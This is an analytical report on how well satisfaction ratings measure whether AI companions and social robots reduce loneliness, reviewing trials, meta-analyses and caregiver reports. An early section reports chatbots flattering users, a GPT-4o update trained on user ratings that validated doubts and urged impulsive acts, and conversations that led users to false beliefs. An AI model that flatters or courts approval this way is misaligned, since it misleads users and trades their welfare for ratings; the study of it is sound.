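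The people whose chatbot took their side were more convinced that they had been right than those whose chatbot disapproved, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. These figures imply average quality ratings of roughly 5.6 out of 7 for the flattering chatbot and 5.1 for the disapproving one, so a survey of either group would have looked like a success.

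It is less clear whether flattery left these people worse off. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the 800 conflicts, and a person who has done nothing wrong shouldn't apologize. The other two experiments partly address this. Participants imagined being the person a large online community had judged to be in the wrong, and flattering replies had much the same effect. But there was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The main outcomes were also intentions and beliefs measured just after one exchange, although Cheng and colleagues did analyze messages that participants wrote to the other person. In those messages, 50% of the flattered group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

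Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A user who thinks a chatbot's opinion is impartial can't easily correct for flattery when she rates the chatbot.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar split in everyday use of Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They used AI to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for those that could disempower people by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common kind of severe case appeared less than once in a thousand.

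Because a risky conversation may do no harm, the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs rated Claude higher than average. Users who had acted on its words against their own values rated it lower than average. Some of them, for instance, had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it. This suggests that ratings can reflect harm that users recognize but miss harm that they don't.

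That result comes partly from the method, however. The classifier's signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and its signs of a regretted action included expressions of regret, so it was partly sorting conversations by how pleased the user was. The data also cover only people who chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

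### When a company trains on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

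A small group of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, finished the release on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later. It has since called the launch the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

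OpenAI let user approval outweigh expert doubts that turned out to be justified, even though it had strong reasons to want to know if something was wrong. It didn't measure anyone's welfare, so this case doesn't show high approval alongside a proven bad outcome.

A company that adjusts its companion to win better ratings may unintentionally select mostly for charm. Suppose it tests many versions, and a quarter of the variation in their ratings comes from how much they help people and the rest from unrelated charm. If it picks a version that scores 8 points above average, only 2 of those points, on average, will reflect extra help. Testing more versions will tend to raise the winner's rating, but three-quarters of each further gain will still come from charm.

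### Distress when a companion changes or closes

Users' reactions when companies alter or close their products are some of the clearest evidence of attachment. De Freitas and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, and from before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's users expressed more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and a stronger sense that their companion's personality had disappeared. People who post on Reddit after an update are likely to be the most upset, so the posts can't show how common such reactions were.

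In surveys by the same group, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and less only than a pet. Yet they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing it than at losing a favorite car or app, which suggests that by mourning they meant more than annoyance at losing a good product.

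*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some users described grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate shut down. Their distress doesn't show whether Soulmate had been good for them, but it does mean that a shutdown can itself be a harm, one that a survey of current users will never include. In an invented example, a companion lowers a man's loneliness by 3 points for 24 months, then closes and, for 3 months, leaves him 12 points lonelier than he would otherwise have been. The closure cancels half of the benefit (12 × 3 = 36, against 3 × 24 = 72), though he would have given the companion top marks in every survey before the closure.

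People can also be attached to a companion and say it is good for them. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, used AI to analyze 1,506 of the top-ranked posts from a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people interested in relationships with AI. Many writers said their lives were better overall, few reported harm, and some admitted to emotional dependence. Coping with model updates and loss was one of the six main themes. However, members vote posts to the top, and a community for people who love their AI partners is unlikely to promote a post by someone who regrets the relationship, even if people may be franker under a pseudonym than in a survey.

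Nguyen and colleagues read users' conversations rather than relying on users' own summaries. They analyzed 114 chats that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated, leaving out those that were purely roleplay. Five people coded the chats for signs of emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that had become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's independence. They also looked separately for signs of harm. They found at least one overreliance behavior in 63% of the chats and harm in 10.5%.

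About 72 chats showed signs of overreliance and 12 showed signs of harm. Even if all 12 were among the 72, at least 60 chats, or 83% of those with signs of overreliance, showed no signs of harm. The true rate of harm may be higher, because a lapsed friendship or trouble at work goes unrecorded unless the user mentions it. People willing to donate their chats may also differ from those who aren't. Even so, it would be a mistake to count every sign of strong attachment as harm.

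### How far the evidence stretches

These studies show that approval and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. Cheng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to flatter people, and Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could disempower them, so neither study can be used to estimate how often an ordinary, well-liked companion fails its users. Products that people love but shouldn't also attract more interest than products they love for good reason. The month-long trial detected no health benefit from added warmth, but it did not find that warmth did harm.

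Companions that please people may often help them too. Someone who dislikes a companion will stop using it, and it can't do them much good after that, so some approval is probably necessary for a lasting benefit. But it is doubtful that approval is enough to show that a companion helps.

Randomized trials of many companions could test whether the better-liked ones reduce loneliness more. With 20 companions, the correlation between approval and effect would have to be at least 0.44 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so this would take many trials. An easier first step would be for every trial to publish its satisfaction scores alongside its loneliness scores, so that the two could be compared.

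### When attachment is part of the benefit

The best reply to this argument is that attachment may be part of what makes a companion valuable. We don't normally dismiss a woman's opinion of her dog because she would be heartbroken if it died, and grief at losing a friend usually suggests the friendship was worth having. De Freitas thinks attachment to AI can be beneficial and that the task is to prevent the dysfunctional kind, which companies can create through abrupt updates or by simulating a companion's distress.

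Kirk and colleagues contrast their results with healthy human relationships, in which the early excitement fades but the bond deepens and brings benefits. In their trial, both the excitement and the sense of being understood declined, while people became sadder to leave. The contrast is fair, but the sense of being understood fell with every version of the chatbot, and faster with the warm ones. The trial is also a poor test of whether a friendship can grow, because people were paid to spend a few minutes a day with an assigned chatbot, and many good friendships would look unpromising after 20 short meetings.

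If attachment is sometimes a benefit, an agency can't simply discount attached users' survey answers. Suppose half of all users become attached, and 95% of those say the companion helped whether or not it did. Among the rest, 85% say so if it helped and 55% if it didn't. Overall, 90% of users would praise a helpful companion and 75% would praise a useless one. These rates gave the likelihood ratio of 1.2 in the earlier example. Praise from attached users would be worthless as evidence, while praise from the others would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so an agency could learn more from the less attached. But this assumes that people get attached to useless companions as readily as to helpful ones. If they mostly get attached to companions that do them good, attachment is itself evidence of benefit, and ignoring attached users would discard that evidence.

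Benefit and dependence would both produce fondness for a companion and distress at a short absence, so neither reaction can distinguish them. The rest of the person's life offers more useful signs. If the companion gives her a secure base, she should spend at least as much time with other people, and make her own decisions at least as confidently, as similar people who don't have one. Dependence is more likely if she turns down visits to stay with it, keeps using it after it has stopped cheering her up, or has tried to cut down and failed. Older people who have lost a spouse or a pet need particular care here, because De Freitas suspects they are especially susceptible to a companion that seems to need looking after.

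One reason for researchers to plan a period without the companion is that how users fare after the first sadness passes would be even more informative. A user who had gained confidence or friends through the companion should keep some of them, but one who had let other relationships lapse could end up lonelier than before she started using it, even if she had sincerely praised it in every survey.

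## Randomized trials of AI companions

Randomized controlled trials, which assign people by chance to get a companion or go without, remove two of the biggest problems with surveys. People who tend to seek out companions end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Natural recovery and regression to the mean also affect both groups about equally, so they largely cancel out when the groups are compared. In the earlier example, where a program's average loneliness score fell from 60 to 54 through regression to the mean alone, the comparison group's average would also fall to 54, showing that the robot did not cause the drop.

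Randomized trials of AI companions are still fairly scarce. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, says that such trials are more common for therapy chatbots, while the evidence on companions is more often qualitative or observational. The existing trials suggest that a companion can relieve loneliness for a short time after a conversation, but the evidence that people are less lonely after several weeks is much weaker.

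### What random assignment leaves in

Researchers who test a drug can give the comparison group a dummy pill, but people know whether there is a talking robot on their kitchen table. If they then rate their own loneliness, the result of the trial is

measured difference = true effect + (reporting error with the companion − reporting error without it)

Randomization cancels out reporting errors that are equally common in both groups, but not errors that depend on who received the companion. If some people habitually understate their loneliness, random assignment will put about as many of them in each group. But if a robot has no effect, and its grateful users understate their loneliness by two points while disappointed people in the comparison group overstate theirs by one, the trial will show a three-point benefit. Enrolling more people would make this estimate more precise but would not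 remove the bias.

The error can also hide a benefit, because a woman who fills in the form on the day she must return the robot may feel lonelier than she has all month. The UCLA Loneliness Scale offers some protection against inflated answers because its questions don't mention a product. But someone who has just spent a month with a companion robot can probably still guess why a researcher is asking whether she lacks companionship.

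Dropout can also reintroduce selection bias. If people who dislike a chatbot quit and those in the comparison group have nothing to quit, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, even though they were randomly assigned.

### A robot with human operators

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, tested a small talking robot called BOCCO emo with people aged 65 and over in and around Tokyo. All lived alone and had scored as lonely on a short questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to have the robot for four weeks and 37 to go without it until afterwards. They analyzed the 68 who finished, 34 in each group. The average age was 82, and 64 of the 68 were women.

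At the end of the trial, 26 of the 34 robot users (76%) said they were satisfied with the service. A satisfaction survey would have produced only this figure. Murayama and Takase also gave both groups the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. Scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 points without it, a difference of 3.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9). Robot users' scores on a 25-point measure of well-being also rose by 1.9 points more than the comparison group's.

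Even a before-and-after survey using a good loneliness scale would have made the robot look more effective than this trial did. If the changes in score roughly follow a bell curve, about 70% of the robot users finished less lonely than they started, but so did about half of the people without a robot. A company that surveyed only its own users could have reported the 70%, although the comparison group suggests that the robot was responsible for about two in seven of those improvements.

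When planning the trial, Murayama and Takase decided that a difference of seven points would be meaningful. They found a difference of less than half that, and even the top of their interval is below seven. But the seven points came from the difference between groups in an earlier trial of Paro, the robotic seal, which doesn't show how large a change an older person would notice or value. A three-point improvement could still be worth having, particularly if it lasted.

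Participants who shade their answers only slightly can produce a difference of that size. Moving three of the 20 answers by one step each changes a person's score by three points. Participants received no payment, so the robot was the main thing the study had given them. Staff from SECOM, one of the companies that ran the robot's message service, handed out the questionnaires when they set up the robot and again when they collected it. The researchers argue that having participants fill in the forms themselves reduced the risk of bias, and they asked everyone to be honest. They concede that participants knew which group they were in and that expectations may have affected the answers.

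However, robot users' ratings of their own health, their confidence in managing it and their trust in other people changed no more than the comparison group's did. If gratitude had led users to give rosier answers to every question, these ratings would probably have improved too. This makes the result more believable but doesn't rule out bias, because a grateful user might be generous only on the questions about loneliness and mood, where she would expect a companion to help. Other researchers could easily run the same check by including a few questions about things a robot is unlikely to change.

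The trial also shows how much users' comments can differ from their reported social contact. Some users wrote that the robot gave them something to talk about with friends, or let them chat with their grandchildren through it, and the researchers concluded from such comments that it increased social interaction. But participants also reported how often they met or phoned friends and family, and these contacts went from 36.6 to 36.8 a month among robot users and from 37.3 to 37.4 in the comparison group. The interval for the robot's effect runs from about eight fewer contacts a month to about eight more, so the robot could have changed how often people were in contact, but the counts are not evidence that it did.

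### Whether the Tokyo trial tested AI

When a user spoke to BOCCO emo, the robot sent the message to trained human operators, who worked in shifts around the clock and wrote an empathetic reply for it to speak. Users exchanged an average of 5.5 messages a day with the operators, with a range of 1 to 18. The robot also delivered automatic reminders and quizzes, and relatives could send messages through it from their phones.

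Murayama and Takase expect their findings to apply to automated robots too, because users described similar experiences in earlier studies of those. That seems too optimistic, because they also report that the human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic and strengthened users' bond with the robot. A 90-year-old woman compared talking to it with talking to a person, and a person was in fact writing its replies. The trial is better evidence for a staffed message service delivered through a robot than for an AI companion. An agency that bought a fully automated robot because of this trial would be leaving out the human-written replies, which may have been what helped.

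The comparison group got no other service in those four weeks, so part of the benefit might have come from regular attention, which a daily phone call could also provide. The researchers excluded people with cognitive or physical impairments, so the trial provides no evidence about users with dementia.

After the trial, the people who had waited also got the robot. Murayama and Takase (2026), in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, combined the data from both groups' months with the robot and found that loneliness scores fell by an average of 2.6 points among 67 people. Since the first group's average fall was 3.7, the second group's must have been only about 1.5. In the paper's statistical model, however, the first group improved about three points less than the second. Both results can be right only if adjusting for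 age, health and other factors reverses the order, so there may be an error.

Individual changes in that analysis ranged from an 18-point fall in loneliness to a 13-point rise. People who had been lonelier beforehand improved more, as did people who saw others less often. But the loneliest people would be expected to improve most even without a robot, because of regression to the mean, so their larger improvement is not a good reason for an agency to give robots to its loneliest clients. Murayama and Takase say they can't attribute that pattern to the robot, and they treat the link with social contact only as a question for future trials.

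*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes another small study that found a similar benefit. Researchers gave an AI care robot to 30 older people who lived alone and compared them with 30 who didn't get one. Over two months, loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the robot group. The review also covers research on Hyodol, another robot for older people. Loneliness fell in some groups of Hyodol users, but by too little to rule out chance.

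### How many people a trial needs

To plan a trial, researchers choose the smallest effect they want to be able to detect and work out how many people that takes. If they will simply compare two groups' average scores at the end, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. Using 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on the risk of finding a benefit or harm when the product has no effect. Using 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

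Murayama and Takase assumed a standard deviation of 10 points. To detect a difference of seven points, they needed 2 × 7.84 × 100 / 49, or 32 people per group, which they raised to 36 to allow for dropouts. To detect a difference of three points, they would have needed about 175 per group, or 195 with the same allowance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

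Their trial nonetheless detected a difference of about three points with 34 people per group, because the researchers compared changes in score, which varied less than the scores themselves. The standard deviation of the changes was 6.3 points with the robot and 4.7 without it. With that much variation, about 54 people per group would be enough to detect a three-point difference. Measuring loneliness at the start as well as the end is therefore one of the cheapest improvements an agency can make, though 54 per group is still more than most robot trials enroll.

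With 34 people per group, the Tokyo trial had about a 60% chance of detecting a true three-point effect. Small trials also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. If the robot's true effect were two points, a trial like this would find a statistically significant benefit about one time in three, and only when chance had pushed the estimate up. The benefit in those trials would average about 3.5 points, so if journals and companies mostly published them, readers would see a larger effect than the true one.

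### What the comparison group does

A trial's result depends heavily on what the comparison group does. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested this. In its first such experiment, people recruited online spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after. The chatbot, Jessie, ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The table gives average loneliness on a 100-point scale. The last column shows how much further loneliness fell with the chatbot than with each alternative.

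| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Extra fall with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | – |
| Talking to the chatbot and believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −3.1 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.4 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 3.7 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 11.7 |

The chatbot's apparent benefit is nearly 12 points compared with sitting alone without a phone, under 4 points compared with watching YouTube, and zero compared with talking to a stranger. Few people spend 15 minutes of a lonely evening doing nothing, and being told to do so made participants lonelier. The comparison with YouTube seems closest to real life.

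These groups were also no longer the randomly assigned ones. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people and excluded 305 for failing a comprehension check, which many may have failed because the question was confusing. They report similar results with those people included. In the group whose chatbot posed as a human, they also dropped the 63% of people who realized it was a chatbot, and they moved participants into this group if no human partner turned up within a minute. Loneliness at the start differed considerably between groups, from 32 to 43, which makes small differences between them hard to trust.

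A later experiment in the same series was larger and had a better comparison. The researchers assigned 1,381 people to 15 minutes with one of three chatbots. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and 2.1 with an assistant that avoided emotional replies, and rose by 0.5 with a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. All participants knew they were talking to a machine and had the same task, so novelty and attention can't easily explain the gap. The most limited chatbot may well have annoyed people, but the companion also reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant, which was less limited.

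Expectations don't fully explain the relief either. In the first experiment, people who talked to the chatbot said they felt less lonely afterwards than they had predicted, though they could have been saying so to be polite. Still, these experiments are good evidence that a warm chatbot can make people feel less lonely right after they use it.

### Relief that does not add up over a week

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the relief continues when people use a chatbot every day. In their week-long experiment, 314 people completed a 15-minute conversation each day, and a comparison group of 362 completed the week only reporting how lonely they were. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 during each conversation. On most days, the chatbot users were less lonely after talking than the comparison group.

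The comparison group, who only answered a few questions each day, also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day. Their loneliness fell by about 8.5 points between the first day and the last, more than the average relief from a conversation. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Regression to the mean and boredom with the questions could also have contributed. A company that had surveyed only its chatbot users at the start and end of the week would have attributed this improvement to its chatbot.

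The gap between the two groups didn't grow detectably, as it should have if each conversation had made people permanently a little less lonely. The chatbot users also answered just after a conversation, when a companion's effect is likely to be strongest, whereas the comparison group answered at no particular moment. More of the chatbot users dropped out (23%, against 14% of the comparison group), though the results were similar when the researchers included those who had dropped out.

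The summary of the working paper version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* described a chatbot that "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The summary of the version published in the Journal of Consumer Research (2026) refers instead to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better. The new wording also matches what Kirk and colleagues found in their month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots. The warm versions left people feeling about 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the sessions, and the warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

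Brief relief is still a benefit. A person who is miserable at 3 a.m. may care much more about the next hour than about her average score a month later, and a companion that comforted her every night would do her some good even if her loneliness returned each morning. But an agency that pays for a robot to reduce isolation usually hopes for more than brief relief.

### A stranger, a chatbot or a diary

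Researchers led by the University of British Columbia ran a two-week trial with 296 students in their first semester, when many people are lonely. They asked one group to text a fellow student they didn't know, one to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, and one to write one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely on the UCLA scale. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and by about 2% in each of the others.

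The journal was an active control, which gave the comparison group something to do. All three groups had a daily task, received the same surveys and knew that someone was interested in how they were. Writing a sentence a day achieved the same 2% as Sam, so that result alone doesn't show that the chatbot itself helped. Students' mood did improve more after using the chatbot than after journaling. "Making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard," Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, told 404 Media.

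The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suspects that the students benefited from giving support as well as receiving it, since they showed much less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. This is only a suggestion, because the researchers didn't control how much support students gave.

The human partners had an advantage unrelated to texting. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) notes that each pair had met briefly in the laboratory before they began, and that a third of the students in that group swapped contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite a participant to a party. The trial is therefore a fair comparison of two services that a university might offer, but a less clean test of whether the same words comfort people more when a human writes them.

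Most of the students weren't very lonely, which left less room for improvement. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people such as older adults, who have fewer chances to meet anyone. She may be right. The Tokyo trial fits that idea, but it fits the students' results even better, because the people in Tokyo who became less lonely were exchanging messages with other people.

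### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a commercial AI companion, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and did their task 6.6 days a week on average. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships.

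Replika may still affect loneliness. If scores on a 20-item loneliness scale vary by about 10 points from person to person, a comparison of 78 people with 77 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 4.5 points. The trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Tokyo. The researchers also paid participants to use Replika, and people who seek it out may get more from it or become more dependent on it.

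After one week and after two, the Replika users scored about half a point higher than the word-game players on a five-point scale measuring their wish for company and support. The difference was gone by the end of the third week. The earlier difference could mean that chatting had made the Replika users keener to see people, or that it had left them wanting something it didn't provide. A satisfaction survey wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

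Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants whether Replika had helped or harmed their relationships with family and friends. The more humanlike participants found Replika, the more they said it had helped, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But those who found it more humanlike did not score higher on an 18-item scale of social health, which asks how people feel about their community and the things they do with others.

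That is close to a direct test of whether users' opinions of a companion match its effects, and the opinions were a poor guide. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers compared people's average levels of social health rather than how much each person's had changed. Someone whose social life went from terrible to mediocre would have good reason to be grateful despite a low score.

### A large trial with no one to compare

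A randomized trial can't show whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one if every participant uses one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of this kind, in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open).

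Loneliness fell slightly over the month, by about 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4, and people also spent slightly less time socializing. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Random assignment supports only the comparisons between chatbot versions. People who used either voice were a little less lonely at the end than those who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 on the same scale after the researchers adjusted for time spent, and people assigned personal conversations were lonelier by 0.03. If answers on the 20-item scale followed the same pattern, all of these differences would be smaller than one point.

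The best-known finding from this trial is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonely may use it more. Researchers have to control the amount of use to separate these explanations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) did this by having 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI for either a day or two weeks. The longer break reduced loneliness.

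### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

Two recent meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, reached different conclusions about loneliness in older people. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) concludes that social robots reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) finds no significant effect. Both measure effects in standard deviations, so if scores on the UCLA loneliness scale have a standard deviation of 10, an effect of −0.1 means that people's scores fell by one point.

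| | Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that measured loneliness | 19, of which 11 had no comparison group | 3, all randomized |
| People in those studies | 1,083 | 190 |
| Average effect on loneliness | −0.59 | −0.67 |
| 95% interval | −0.92 to −0.26 | −2.57 to 1.23 |

The two averages are almost the same, but how sure the researchers can be depends on which studies they accepted. Gou and colleagues admitted only randomized trials of products that use AI, and found three that measured loneliness. The results of those three trials varied widely. On the UCLA scale, the review's interval would run from a benefit of about 26 points to a harm of about 12, so it excludes almost no plausible effect.

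The interval is that wide partly because the method is deliberately cautious. Three trials make it very hard to estimate how much results vary between trials, and the method Gou and colleagues used allows for this by multiplying the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. The usual multiplier would have given an interval from about −1.54 to 0.20, which still includes zero. Three small trials can't settle whether companions reduce loneliness, and Gou and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low, so their review doesn't prove that companions have no effect.

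Taken together, seven trials found a small reduction in depression, of 0.25 standard deviations. The reduction was clear only for products that give people mental exercises, where it was 0.40. For products meant to provide company it was 0.07, with an interval from a moderate reduction (0.47) to a smaller increase (0.33). The trials also use the label "AI" loosely, since they include Paro, a robot that responds to touch and sound but can't hold a conversation, and a computerized training program for healthy older people.

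### Why controlled studies looked better

In the meta-analysis by Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, studies with a comparison group found a larger average benefit (−0.88) than studies without one (−0.40). A comparison group is supposed to remove false improvement, so anyone who distrusts surveys would expect the opposite. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that more rigorous studies measure the robots' true effect more accurately.

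Users who say a companion helps them could be right, and a comparison group sometimes reveals a benefit that a study would otherwise miss. If residents of a nursing home are getting lonelier but those with a robot stay the same, only a study with a comparison group will find the effect. The people told to do nothing for 15 minutes also became lonelier, which made the chatbot look better.

However, the gap between −0.88 and −0.40 may not be real. The average for the eight controlled studies is imprecise, with an interval from −1.71 to about zero, and a rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.2. One of the eight, a Turkish study that gave robotic cats to hospital patients, had only 36 participants but found a very large effect and supplied four of the 20 results behind the controlled average.

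The controlled and uncontrolled studies also took place in different settings. Seven of the eight controlled studies were in nursing homes, a hospital or a dementia care center, while six of the 11 uncontrolled studies were in institutions, even counting independent living facilities. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found larger effects in institutions than in people's own homes, so controlled studies might look better because of where researchers ran them. Looking within one study is a safer way to learn how a comparison group changes the result. In the Tokyo study, accounting for the comparison group reduced a 3.7-point improvement to 3.1, and in the week-long chatbot experiment, people who never used the chatbot improved too.

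A comparison group also can't correct for what people choose to report. Participants who get a robot may report benefits out of courtesy to its owner, and those who don't may give worse reports out of disappointment. Either would make the controlled average larger. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash left the questions about blinding out of their quality checklist, reasoning that blinding is practically impossible with a robot and studies shouldn't lose marks for it. That is fair to the researchers who ran the studies, but the possible bias remains, so a score of 19 out of 24 on the shortened checklist makes a study look more trustworthy than it is.

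Small studies with disappointing results also seem to be missing. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash plotted each result against its precision and found the lopsided pattern that appears when such studies go unpublished. They argue that the pattern may have another explanation, since robots are unlikely to make people much lonelier and studies showing that they did would be rare anyway. But a handful of missing small trials would lower the average even if they had found no effect rather than harm, and at least one small trial, of ElliQ in Toronto and San Francisco, has no posted results.

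The trials that Gou and colleagues reviewed lasted at most 12 weeks, and the largest had 142 participants. Detecting a three-point difference from final scores alone would require 175 people in each group. A single trial of that size would include nearly twice as many people as the three loneliness trials in their review combined.

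## Reports from caregivers and trained observers

Users know whether they have a companion, so their own ratings can be biased even in a randomized trial. Researchers can rely less on those ratings by having other people assess the user. A relative or care worker can answer for the user (a proxy report). A clinician can interview both the user and someone who knows her well, then make a judgment. Trained observers can code her behavior on video, ideally without knowing whether she got the companion. Proxy reports are the cheapest of these, but caregivers also know about the companion and may benefit from it.

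### How closely caregivers and patients agree

Most research on proxy reports for vulnerable adults concerns dementia, where caregivers tend to rate a person's quality of life lower than the person does. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues (2018) compared 1,330 pairs of ratings from eight European countries on this scale, which runs from 13 to 52. People with dementia who lived at home rated their quality of life at 33.5 on average, while the relatives and friends who cared for them rated it at 28.8. The gap was only one point in nursing homes, where the average rating was 32.5 from residents and 31.5 from staff.

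That small gap hides large disagreements in both directions. For about 95% of nursing home residents, the staff member's rating was between 13.4 points below and 11.4 points above the resident's own, on a scale with only 39 points between bottom and top. Staff can therefore get close to a home's average while disagreeing badly with many of its residents.

*Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies of how people with dementia and their caregivers rate the person's quality of life. In the few studies that measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor, the average was 0.3. When caregivers gave their own opinion, the gap between the two ratings grew from 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia to 1.28 in severe dementia. One likely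 reason for the gap is that relatives compare the person with how they were before the illness, whereas people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers.

Caregivers' ratings also depend on how the question is worded. One study in the review asked caregivers both for their own opinion and for the answer they thought the patient would give. Patients rated themselves at 34.7 on average on the QOL-AD. Caregivers rated them at 29.5 in their own opinion and 32.1 when answering as the patient would, which halved the gap. A company that switched from the first question to the second between surveys could report an improvement of two or three points even if users' quality of life had not changed.

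Caregivers don't always rate a patient's quality of life lower than the patient does. In *Patient and caregiver perspectives on quality of life in dementia*, a study of 272 South Asian pairs, 60 caregivers gave the higher score. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.385, so they can't both be very accurate. If their errors were unrelated and both groups were equally accurate, each group's ratings would correlate with the patients' true quality of life at √0.385, or 0.62. If the patients' ratings correlated at 0.8 instead, the caregivers' would correlate at only 0.48.

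### What caregivers can see

Disagreement between users and caregivers doesn't by itself show who is wrong, but other evidence sometimes makes it fairly clear. *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures* (Griffiths, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports ratings from 50 English care homes. Of the residents who could answer, 76% said they had no problems looking after themselves. Staff said this of 14% of residents, and relatives of 10%. Residents with milder dementia were more likely to answer, which explains some of the difference, but people living in care homes usually need help with washing or dressing, so the staff were probably closer to the truth.

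Caregivers should also be able to report reliably on pacing, shouting, broken sleep and how much someone does all day. A husband whose wife wakes him four times a night may know more about her sleep than she remembers in the morning. Loneliness is much harder to see. A daughter who visits every Sunday may never see her mother lonely, because her mother has company whenever she is there.

Mood is also difficult to assess. In *Concordance of self- and informant-rated depressive symptoms in nursing home residents*, O'Sullivan, Schweighart and colleagues (2022) compared what 162 residents with dementia in Berlin said about their own depression with what nursing staff reported. Agreement (kappa) was 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Neither group's answers matched who was taking antidepressants.

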